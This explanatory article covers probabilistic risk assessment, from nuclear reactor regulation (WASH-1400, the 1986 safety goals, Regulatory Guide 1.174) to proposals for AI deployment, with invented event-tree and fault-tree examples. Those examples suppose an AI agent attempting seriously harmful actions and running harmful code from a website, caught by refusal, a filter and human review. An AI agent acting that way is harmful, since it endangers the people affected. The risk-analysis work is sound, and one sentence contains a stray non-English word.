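# Probabilistic risk assessment for AI deployment and the use of risk frequencies as decision thresholds

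## What probabilistic risk assessment is

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will cause serious harm and how bad the harm would be. An analyst lists the chains of events that could end in a disaster, estimates the frequency or probability of each event, and combines these estimates into a few summary figures. Engineers developed the method for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, and nuclear regulators now compare its results with numerical limits. Some researchers want the same for artificial intelligence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes an arrangement in which AI developers model the risks of a system, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits on risk before they allow deployment.

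Suppose a developer must decide whether to deploy an AI system, and its risk team reports a rate of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 per year. The team must have calculated this rate from a model of how things go wrong, since nobody has observed the system for 10,000 years. A catastrophe could happen in any year. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe within t years is 1 − e^(−t/10,000), which is about 0.1% over a decade and 1% over a century. This rate is for a single system. If a hundred companies each run such a system, the expected number of catastrophes is one per century, and with a thousand companies it is one per decade.

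A single figure of this kind at the end of an assessment is called a top-level risk frequency. A deployment decision is risk-based if the developer deploys whenever the figure is below a limit, and risk-informed if the developer weighs the figure alongside other factors, such as the system's benefits and the quality of the evidence.

### Risk as three questions

A risk assessment answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Kaplan and Garrick (1981) posed the questions in this form in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* and defined risk as the complete set of triplets R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage.

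If the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the likelihoods starting from the worst one, the result is a risk curve. It gives, for any level of damage, the likelihood of that much damage or more. Here is a small example with invented numbers for an AI system:

| Scenario | Times per year | People harmed | Times per year with this much harm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosage advice reaches patients | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1101 |
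| Faulty control of a chemical plant | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0101 |
| Help with a biological attack | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.0001 |

Many people define risk as probability times consequence. For this system, that gives 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 people harmed in an average year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent smaller accident as equal whenever their products match, as they do here for the biological attack and the chemical plant. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the average is also not enough for a decision maker who cares more about the extremes than the mean.

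A top-level risk frequency is only one point on the curve. The figure of one catastrophe in 10,000 years is the bottom row of the table, and it depends heavily on the minimum harm the analyst counts as a catastrophe. If that minimum were 1,000 people harmed, the same system would cause a catastrophe about once every 99 years.

Even if the developer knew the whole curve, they couldn't decide what to do from it alone. Kaplan and Garrick argued that nobody can call a risk acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person takes on a risk for the benefits that come with it and refuses it if another option gives the same benefits with less risk. For a similar reason, Paté-Cornell says the analyst should estimate the risk from facts alone, leaving the decision maker to then apply their own attitude to risk.

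### Frequency, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

In PRA, "frequency" and "probability" have different meanings, although people often use them interchangeably. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the number of turbine failures per year of operation. The trials can be imaginary, such as running the same plant for millions of years and counting the failures. A probability is a degree of belief, and it also applies to one-off events. To give such a number a fixed meaning, Kaplan and Garrick imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who is as confident that an event will happen as that they will draw a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives the event a probability of 0.632.

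Analysts need both probability and frequency because they seldom know the frequency they are trying to estimate. They assign probabilities to its possible values, which Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". These values can be averaged into one number, but the average can hide the chance of a much higher frequency. Suppose one analyst is nearly certain that an AI system will cause one catastrophe in 10,000 years. A colleague gives a 90% probability to one in 100,000 years and a 10% probability to one in about 1,100 years. Both averages are about one in 10,000 years (for the colleague, 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.00091 = 0.0001), but the colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that the true frequency is about nine times the average.

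Paté-Cornell uses a die to explain two kinds of uncertainty. Players know that each face of a fair die has a one in six chance, but they still can't predict the next throw. This is aleatory uncertainty, or variation in the world. If the die may be loaded, the players don't know the chances either, and this lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. A long series of throws will reduce epistemic uncertainty by revealing a loaded die, but it won't help predict the next throw of a fair one. Touzet and colleagues consider most of the uncertainty about advanced AI epistemic. They attribute it to the short historical record, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and training that produces systems even their developers find hard to interpret.

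Kaplan and Garrick argue that a probability can express belief without being mere opinion, because two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same number. This may be true of ideal reasoners, but real experts have disagreed widely. One dispute, which began in 1969, concerned reactors whose emergency shutdown fails when a routine disturbance calls for it. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the manufacturer General Electric put the odds of such an event at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the regulator, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

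### How reactor safety became probabilistic

Before 1975, American reactor designers chose a set of "credible" accidents and equipped the plant to cope with each, without calculating the likelihood of a disaster. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the loss of outside electrical power as an example of an accident on the list, and a meteor strike as one that designers knew was possible but left off. Regulators counted on the containment building to hold if the equipment failed.

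The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to estimate the probabilities of accidents, but Wellock, the historian of its successor agency, describes repeated failures. A 1957 study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, and the AEC could add only that the experts it had polled thought this very unlikely. For a 1965 update, one estimate was as high as one major accident per 500 years of operation, while another ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC didn't publish the update. In 1966, experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment. Regulators could no longer argue that the worst accident would be contained, so they had to argue that it was very improbable, and they had no good way of showing this.

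In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a new study with Saul Levine of its own staff. By the time they finished, Congress had replaced the AEC as regulator with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, was the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident. The team therefore modeled accidents as combinations of smaller failures, using two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees.

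The result surprised its authors. In 1973, before he had done much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen had told the commissioners to expect about one chance in a million of a core melt with serious health effects. Wellock reports that the 1974 draft put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, and that most of the risk came from problems that had seemed minor: small coolant leaks, human error, and failures with a common cause.

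The executive summary was more reassuring. In one table, the NRC listed a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident, with 100 plants operating, as one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. The NRC używał a model for the reactor figure, whereas the motor vehicle figure came from counting deaths. The summary put the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities at only a factor of five in either direction.

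After criticism from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was confident that the error bounds were far too narrow. Data were often sparse, some of the statistics were doubtful, and nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. In January 1979 the commissioners accepted these findings in a policy statement, which the NRC's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). They withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable.

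In the same statement, the NRC still supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Under the instructions that Hendrie enclosed, staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs or to judge which accident chains mattered most, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. In the terms above, the NRC allowed risk-informed decisions but not risk-based ones.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors. WASH-1400 had identified both as important contributors to risk, and the accident restored its reputation. As a single event, the accident was good evidence for the study's ranking of accidents but much weaker evidence for any particular rate. By 1982 NRC chairman Nunzio Palladino was calling PRA important to licensing reviews and reactor design, according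 to the agency's blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The agency formally endorsed PRA in a policy statement in 1995.

Two top-level figures from this field now serve as the model for AI. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage a reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the expected number per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. Engineers report both because core damage does not always harm the public. The Three Mile Island accident damaged the core but released no significant dose to people outside the plant. Anyone who wants a similar figure for an AI system has to decide which outcome to count in place of core damage, and whether to count it per year, per system or per use.

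### What changes with a learned system

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by its designers. The best-known examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots. Three features of learned systems make PRA difficult to apply.

AI models have no separable components with known failure rates. A reactor is made of pumps, valves and relays, and operators can count how often each type fails. When parts were new, analysts could borrow data from similar ones. Paté-Cornell mentions, for example, that naval submarine reactors provided experience for the first nuclear power plants. Touzet and colleagues point out that an optimisation procedure working in billions or trillions of dimensions produces an AI model, and that its developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. An analyst can still find failure rates for the servers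 and access controls around the model, but has to assess the model itself more or less as one block.

Operators run a reactor for one purpose and within written limits, but users bring a general-purpose AI system tasks that its developer never thought of, and some users want to do harm. This makes it hard to know the system's operational profile, the distribution of inputs and situations it will meet in use. Test results are more informative the closer the test is to real conditions, and Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can give certainty about how it behaves elsewhere, or how it interacts with users and other models.

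A failure rate measured for an AI system may not hold after developers retrain the model, connect it to new tools or rewrite its instructions. Even an unchanged model can respond differently when the surrounding text is different. Reactors change too, but an engineer who replaces a pump knows which part of the risk model to revise.

None of this immediately rules out PRA, since Rasmussen's team also had no record of the disaster it was studying. But the team did have some records for the system's components, and it is unclear what the components of a learned system would be.

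### What the final figure takes for granted

A top-level risk frequency covers only the scenarios in the model, so relying on it means assuming that analysts can list the important failure modes. Critics of WASH-1400 said that they can't, because the list of possible accidents is infinite and every analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding an "other" category for everything nobody has thought of. Analysts can start with a guess at its probability and update it on the evidence, which always includes the fact that no accident of this kind has happened yet.

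That fact is stronger evidence when the record is longer. If unlisted catastrophes happen once in 10,000 years, the probability of ten years without one is 99.9%. If they happen once in 100 years, it is still 90%, so a ten-year record barely helps to distinguish a fairly safe system from a very dangerous one. For 3,000 years without one, the two probabilities would be 74% and practically zero. A large fleet of reactors can accumulate thousands of reactor-years of experience, but the developer of a new AI model starts with almost none.

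Kaplan and Garrick also replied that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted risks, so incompleteness alone can't favour one option over another. That doesn't seem to follow, because the unlisted risks may be much larger for one option than for another. A developer choosing between a new model and one with years of service, for example, knows far more about how the old one fails.

The figure is also reliable only if failures are independent or the analyst can model how they depend on each other. The probability that failures A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If one in ten of the first safeguard's failures also disables the second, both fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

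Multiplying the probabilities of independent failures also quickly produces tiny numbers. Five independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in a quadrillion demands, which is about General Electric's figure for a failed shutdown. E. P. Epler, the consultant who started that dispute, estimated about one failed shutdown per 1,000 demands. Wellock notes that Epler had allowed for electrical fires and manufacturing defects that disable all the redundant parts together, and such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. AI developers may face the same problem when they use one learned system as a safeguard for another. If both were trained on similar data, an input that causes the first to fail may well cause the second to fail too.

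## How event trees and fault trees yield a single frequency

To calculate a top-level risk frequency, an analyst first chooses which outcome to count. Reactor analysts can stop at three points. A Level 1 PRA ends with damage to the core, a Level 2 PRA continues to the release of radioactive material, and a Level 3 PRA continues to the effects on people outside the plant. Each further level requires more models, such as those of weather and evacuation at Level 3. A Level 1 frequency is therefore the easiest to calculate, but it is the least direct measure of the harm people care about.

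The AI system in this example and all its numbers are invented. A company runs an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and the analysis counts each seriously harmful action that the agent completes.

### Following an event forward

The analyst next lists the initiating events. The NRC's *PRA Technology and Regulatory Perspectives* (2016), a training course for reactor inspectors, recommends looking for them in earlier risk assessments, plant records and industry databases. The analyst then groups events that require the same response, so that one event tree can cover them all, and assigns each group a frequency.

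Estimates of how often an initiating event occurs can differ widely between sources. In an NRC comparison, the estimate for a large coolant leak was once in 2,000 reactor-years in a study of the North Anna plant in Virginia, but once in 400,000 in industry-wide data. The frequency of an accident is proportional to the frequency of its initiating event, so the choice between these two figures alone changes the calculated frequency of accidents that begin with a large leak by a factor of 200.

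The only initiating event is the AI agent attempting a seriously harmful action, which happens 100 times a year. Three safeguards respond in turn. The model may refuse to go through with the action, an automatic filter may block it, and a human reviewer may stop it. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.01.

An event tree starts with the initiating event on the left and splits at each safeguard into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Three splits could produce eight paths, but once one safeguard has stopped the action, the later ones make no difference. The analyst prunes those branches, which leaves four paths:

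| Path | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 100 × 0.99 | 99 |
| The model fails to refuse, the filter blocks | 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Both fail, the reviewer stops the action | 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| All three fail and harm occurs | 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The last row is the top-level risk frequency, 0.0001 per year, or one harmful action in 10,000 years. The first number in each product is a frequency, and the rest are probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the earlier events in the path, so the filter's 0.01 has to be its failure rate on attempts that the model has already failed to refuse. If those attempts are also harder for the filter to catch, 0.0001 is too low.

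The analyst also has to define success for each safeguard, and this definition can matter as much as the data. After a large leak, some reactors rely on tanks that flood the core with water. According to the NRC, the Fort Calhoun plant needed all three of its available tanks to work, while Millstone 2 needed only two out of three. If each tank independently failed once in 100 demands, Fort Calhoun's system would fail about 3% of the time and Millstone 2's about 0.03%. Event trees and fault trees usually have only two outcomes for each event, so for an AI filter, the analyst would have to decide whether blocking half of a set of dangerous instructions is a success.

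Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that extends well beyond the developer's safeguards. It starts with the release of a model that can produce convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into giving away passwords or access. The branches are whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power grid failure. Most of these branches depend on attackers and their targets, so the developer can't find their probabilities just by testing the model.

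### Tracing a failure back to its causes

An event tree shows that human review fails once in 100 times, but not why. To find the causes, the analyst draws a fault tree. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) describes the method as specifying an undesired state of a system and then finding all the credible ways it can occur. Here the undesired state, at the top of the fault tree, is the failure of human review, which is the failure branch of the event tree.

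Human review of the agent can fail because nothing alerts the reviewer (probability 0.004) or because the reviewer misses an alert (0.006). Either cause is enough, so an OR gate connects them to the failure above. When a failure needs all of its causes at once, as with the three safeguards, the analyst uses an AND gate and multiplies the probabilities. For an OR gate with two causes, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which subtracts the overlap because the sum counts it twice. If the two causes are independent, the exact probability that review fails is 0.004 + 0.006 − 0.000024 = 0.009976. Analysts usually ignore the overlap and write 0.01, which they call the rare-event approximation. It never underestimates the probability, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes it as typically accurate when the basic probabilities are below 0.1. It can be badly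 wrong for larger ones. For independent causes with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is 1 but the correct probability is 0.76. An AI safeguard that skilled attackers defeat 40% of the time would therefore need the exact formula.

The calculated probability also depends on how the analyst groups the gates. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its causes are convincing fake media AND a failure of human oversight to detect them OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. They don't specify the grouping. Suppose the four causes are independent and each has a probability of 0.1. If targeting or amplification is enough by itself, the campaign succeeds with probability 0.2. If it always needs fake media and at least one of the other three, the probability is 0.027.

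### From cut sets to a total

The same failure may appear in several places in a large fault tree, and multiplying probabilities up through the gates then gives the wrong answer. Analysts avoid this by reducing the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that cause the failure at the top.

The NRC demonstrates this with an electric motor that fails to stop. The motor stops when a coil opens a breaker, and the coil can receive current through either of two switches. Each switch fails to close with probability 0.04, and both draw on one power supply, which fails with probability 0.05. The probability of no current through a given switch is therefore 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.002 = 0.088. Treating the two paths as independent would give 0.088² ≈ 0.0077, but a power supply failure cuts off both. The coil gets no current when (supply or switch 1) and (supply or switch 2)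 fail, which reduces to a failure of supply or (switch 1 and switch 2). The probability of that is about 0.052, almost seven times as high as 0.0077.

With the breaker (0.01) and the coil (0.02) included, the fault tree has four minimal cut sets: the breaker, the coil, the power supply, and both switches together. The rare-event approximation gives 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.0016 = 0.0816, compared with an exact value of 0.0798.

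The AI agent has two minimal cut sets. In both, the model fails to refuse and the filter fails. In one, nothing alerts the reviewer, and in the other, the reviewer misses the alert. Multiplying their probabilities by 100 attempts a year gives 0.00004 and 0.00006, which add up to the same 0.0001 as before. Some real systems have had more than one million cut sets, according to NASA, and software leaves out those below a cutoff such as one in a trillion.

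The analyst repeats this for every initiating event and adds the results. In an exercise for inspectors, the NRC gives a plant a CDF of 0.00007 per year. Small leaks happen once in 1,000 years and contribute 15% of the total. Large leaks happen once in 20,000 years and contribute 3%, even though the safeguards are about four times as likely to fail after a large leak. The inspectors then learn that poorly supported pipes have doubled the frequency of small leaks, which raises the CDF to about 0.00008 per year. They can calculate this without redoing the trees because only one input has changed.

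### Uncertainty in the inputs

Analysts usually express their uncertainty about an input with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution. This suits numbers that may be wrong by some factor, because the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it.

The median m and the error factor EF define the distribution. The true value has a 5% chance of being below m/EF and a 5% chance of being above m × EF. The mean is m × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(EF)/1.645, so it is always higher than the median. For example, NASA reproduces an entry from a Space Shuttle risk assessment for leaks from a burst disk, a seal designed to break under pressure. The analysts had no recorded failures, and they chose a median of 6.6 leaks per million hours and an error factor of 15. This makes the mean 25.5 leaks per million hours, nearly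 four times the median.

Analysts mostly use Monte Carlo sampling to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the final frequency. A computer draws a value for every input from its distribution and calculates the final frequency. It repeats this 10,000 times or more, and the results form a distribution for the final frequency.

Suppose the company treats its 100 attempts a year and the three failure probabilities of 0.01 as medians of independent lognormal distributions, each with an error factor of 3. Their product is also lognormal, so a formula gives the same answer as sampling. The error factor of the product is 3 to the power of √4, or 9. The median is still 0.0001 harmful actions a year, but the 5th percentile is 0.000011 and the 95th is 0.0009. The mean is 0.00024, or one in about 4,100 years. The company could honestly report either the median, which is one in 10,000 years,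 or the mean, and its choice could determine whether the system meets a limit.

The calculation assumes that errors in the inputs are independent. NASA recommends using the same draw for several inputs when they rest on the same data. If the company estimated all three safeguards' failure probabilities from one set of simulated attacks, and those attacks were too easy, all three estimates would be too low. Using the same draw for all three safeguards leaves the median at 0.0001 but raises the error factor to 32 and the mean to 0.00093. Shared estimation errors are a separate problem from safeguards that actually fail together.

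*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) notes that the uncertainty about a single contributor to a reactor's CDF can span several orders of magnitude, while the total has a much smaller spread. The total is a sum, so an overestimate for one accident can offset an underestimate for another. The invented AI system has only one chain of events, so the errors in its estimate multiply and nothing offsets them.

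### Two systems with the same average

Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that average harm doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from a rare disaster. Suppose system A has ten accidents a year that kill one person each, and system B has one accident in 10,000 years that kills 100,000. Both kill an average of ten people a year. The operator of system A will find out within months whether the estimate is roughly right, and can fix the causes as they appear. The operator of system B will probably never see an accident, and if one does happen, it will be too late to learn from it.

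An F-N curve shows the difference between systems A and B. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. For each number N, it gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N people or more. Analysts usually draw it on logarithmic scales. For system A, F is 10 at one death and zero from two deaths upward. For system B, F is 0.0001 from one death to 100,000 deaths and zero beyond that. Adding up F for every whole number N gives the expected deaths per year, which is 10 × 1 for system A and 0.0001 × 100,000 for system B. Both totals are 10 because the average depends only on the area under the curve, which can be the same for curves of different shapes.

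To draw the curve from an event tree, the analyst needs a number of deaths for every path that ends in harm. If nine in ten of the AI agent's completed harmful actions kill one person and the rest kill 1,000 each, F is 0.0001 at one death and 0.00001 from two to 1,000 deaths. The 1,000-death accidents account for 99% of the expected deaths, but the top-level frequency would be the same if they killed one person each. Because the inputs are uncertain, each Monte Carlo run produces its own curve, and the full result is a band of curves.

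### Which failures matter most

The company can also use the same trees to find out what to fix. Analysts measure the importance of each failure by changing its probability and recalculating the total. In the example so far, all three safeguards are equally important, because harm requires all three to fail. Suppose the company then discovers a second initiating event. Once a year, the agent runs harmful code from a website, and the model has no chance to refuse. Only the filter and human review remain, so this event adds 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and doubles the total to 0.0002.

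| Failure | Share of the total | Total if it never happens | Total if it always happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails to refuse | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| The filter fails | 100% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Nothing alerts the reviewer | 40% | 0.00012 | 0.02 |
| The reviewer misses the alert | 60% | 0.00008 | 0.02 |

The Fussell-Vesely importance of a failure is the share of the total frequency that comes from cut sets that include it. Risk reduction worth is how far the total falls if the failure never happens, which is the most that an improvement could achieve. Risk achievement worth is how far the total rises if the failure always happens, which shows what the company most needs to keep working. The Birnbaum measure is the difference between the total if the failure always happens and the total if it never happens, so it doesn't depend on how likely the failure is at present.

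In this example, the company would gain more from improving the filter than from training the model to refuse more reliably, because a perfect filter would eliminate the modeled risk while perfect refusal would only halve it. Within human review, alerts that reviewers overlook contribute more to the risk than alerts that are never raised.

Practitioners often trust these rankings more than the total. NASA reports that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic failures accounted for more than 90% of the probability of the top event. Failures often differed in importance by orders of magnitude, so the ranking didn't depend on precise data. If the AI agent makes 1,000 harmful attempts a year instead of 100, the total is 5.5 times as high as the company thought, but the filter is still more important than the model's refusal. The NRC likewise tells its inspectors that "bottom line" numbers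 such as CDF matter less to them than understanding why some accidents are more likely than others.

Siu and colleagues reject the stronger claim that the numbers are meaningless and only the insights count. They argue that the most valuable output depends on the decision, and some regulatory decisions compare core damage frequency (CDF) with a numerical guideline. The ranking of failures isn't enough to decide whether to deploy. If both initiating events were 1,000 times as frequent, every failure would have the same share of the total, and the company would still improve the filter first. But the system would cause serious harm once every five years instead of once every 5,000.

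## Where numerical safety limits come from

A total frequency of one harmful action in 5,000 years can be used to decide whether to deploy an AI system only if someone has already set a maximum acceptable frequency. PRA estimates the risk but can't supply that limit. American nuclear regulators first judged how much risk a power plant may add to the lives of people living nearby, then looked for accident frequencies that would keep a plant within that limit.

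### The 1986 safety goals

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explain more clearly how safe a reactor must be. In the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts what followed. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the utilities, suggested an upper bound of one in 10,000 on a person's yearly risk of death, about the risk people accept in routine living. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed one in 100,000. The NRC's final policy statement of 1986 works out to one in 2 million for prompt death in an accident.

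The statement begins with two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Their risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Two numerical objectives show whether plants achieve this:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
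- For people within ten miles, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes.

The NRC chose 0.1% because people living near a plant would then have no special reason for concern, though it added that a larger share would not necessarily be a significant risk. An earlier draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have made the objective easier to meet by including many people at low risk.

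Neither of the 1986 objectives limits the total number of deaths or gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), pointed out in 1985 that even the cancer objective concerns individual risk, since it doesn't depend on how many people the plant affects. A reactor beside a city therefore faces the same limit as one in a desert. The ACRS's own 1980 proposal had limited total deaths as well as individual risk, and had given large accidents extra weight through a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. If this is an exponent, as is usual in such formulas, an accident with 100,000 deaths counts as 100,000^1.2, or a million, deaths. System B from the earlier example, with one such accident in 10,000 years, would then count as ten times worse than system A, although both kill ten people in an average year.

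To turn 0.1% into a yearly risk, someone has to choose the background rates. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, sets out the arithmetic that NRC staff use:

- Prompt death: 0.001 × 0.0005 accidental deaths per person per year = 0.0000005, or one in 2 million.
- Cancer death: 0.001 × 0.002 cancer deaths per person per year = 0.000002, or one in 500,000.

The accident rate comes from the 1970s, when road deaths made up about half of it. By 2022 the rate had risen to 0.00068, largely because of drug overdoses, and using that rate would loosen the limit to about one in 1.5 million. White doubts that overdoses belong among the accidents to which people are "generally exposed". Cancer deaths have fallen to 0.0014 per person per year, ranging from 0.00116 in Utah to 0.00178 in Mississippi. White regards a background of 0.0015 to 0.002 as conservative because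 it covers all groups. But a higher background permits more risk from the reactor, so a fixed limit of one in 500,000 is lenient for people with a low cancer risk. In Utah it is 0.17% of the background rather than 0.1%.

### From a risk of death to a frequency of core damage

Calculating a neighbour's risk of death takes a Level 3 PRA. The NRC wanted figures that operators could check with a Level 1 or Level 2 PRA, and derived them from the limit on that risk. The neighbour's risk is the frequency of an accident times the probability that the accident kills them, so the highest acceptable frequency is the risk limit divided by that probability.

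White reproduces the staff's calculation, which uses probabilities from a Level 3 PRA of the Surry plant in Virginia. After the worst large early release considered, a person nearby has a 3% chance of prompt death. The limit on LERF is therefore 0.0000005 / 0.03 = 0.0000167 per reactor-year, which the staff rounded down to 0.00001, or one in 100,000. For core damage, the staff assumed that the containment always fails and that people evacuate before the release. The worst such accident gives a person a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer, so the limit on CDF is 0.000002 / 0.004 = 0.0005. The staff rounded this down to 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

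These assumptions are very cautious. The calculation treats every accident as the worst one, yet the release used for the LERF figure accounts for only 8% of the risk of prompt death at Surry, and the release used for the CDF figure accounts for only 0.2% of the cancer risk. Adding up the risks from the plant's accidents gives a neighbour a risk of prompt death of about one in 60 million per year, about one-thirtieth of the objective. But these figures all come from one plant, and White notes that data from another would give different limits.

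The cancer calculation shows that a limit of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years is strict enough to meet the health objective, but the ACRS and the Atomic Industrial Forum had chosen that figure for other reasons. The ACRS included it in its 1980 proposal. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with great confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and other causes of multiple failures, so it added a separate limit on releases after a melt. The Atomic Industrial Forum reached the same figure by asking that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island happen only once in several decades across all reactors. With 250 reactors, one in 10,000 per reactor-year means one every 40 years. The NRC left the figure out of the 1986 statement but in 1990 called it a useful benchmark.

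LERF (large early release frequency) replaced an earlier figure for large releases. In 1986 the commissioners suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". After several years of looking for a definition, the staff concluded in 1993 that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop looking. In 1997 the staff proposed a figure of one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years, which they had estimated from existing PRAs.

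### Goals, not limits

The NRC has repeatedly refused to use these numbers alone to decide whether a plant gets a licence. In its 1986 statement, the agency said the goals were not meant as "a sole basis for licensing decisions". In 1990 the commissioners added that PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. By law, a plant must provide "adequate protection". The agency judges this case by case and presumes it when a plant complies with its regulations. The ACRS wanted the agency to use the goals to judge the regulations, by checking whether the plants built under them were safe enough as a group.

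In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), Travers, then the agency's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that the safety goal policy was not a regulation but had influenced regulatory actions, mainly through the guidelines for deciding when existing plants must make safety improvements. The commissioners declined to issue his updated version, and the 1986 text still stands.

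Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, gives risk figures a more formal role. According to White, NRC staff wanted applicants to demonstrate that they met the health objectives, which would have made the objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. The commissioners rejected this proposal. Under the final rule, applicants must show defence in depth and an appropriate level of safety based on "comprehensive risk metrics", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* explains that applicants propose both the metrics and the associated performance objectives, so they have to defend their choice of limit as well as their estimate.

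### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The most detailed American procedure for combining a risk figure with other evidence is Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It applies when the operator of a licensed plant wants to change something that needs NRC approval, such as testing certain valves less often. The operator calculates how much the change would raise CDF and LERF, and the NRC's response depends on the size of the increase:

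| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers the change only if total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider the change |

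If a plant has a CDF of 0.00007 and a proposal would add 0.000005, the increase is in the middle row and the new total is 0.000075, so the NRC would consider the proposal if the LERF figures also qualify. It would not consider the same proposal from a plant with a CDF of 0.00012. If the proposal added only 0.0000008, the NRC could consider it at both plants, but the second plant's operator might have to explain why it wasn't reducing its risk instead. Small increases accumulate, so the NRC expects operators to track the combined effect of their changes.

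The comparison uses means, so the AI company in the earlier example could not pass by reporting its lower median. The NRC also expects operators to account for estimates that are based on the same data. In that example, doing so made the mean almost four times as high.

Meeting the numbers satisfies only one of five principles. An operator who wants to test valves less often must also show that the change complies with current regulations, unless it requests an exemption. The change must be consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection between a fault and the public. It must also preserve sufficient safety margins between what equipment can withstand and what it would have to withstand in an accident. The operator must then monitor the valves after the change.

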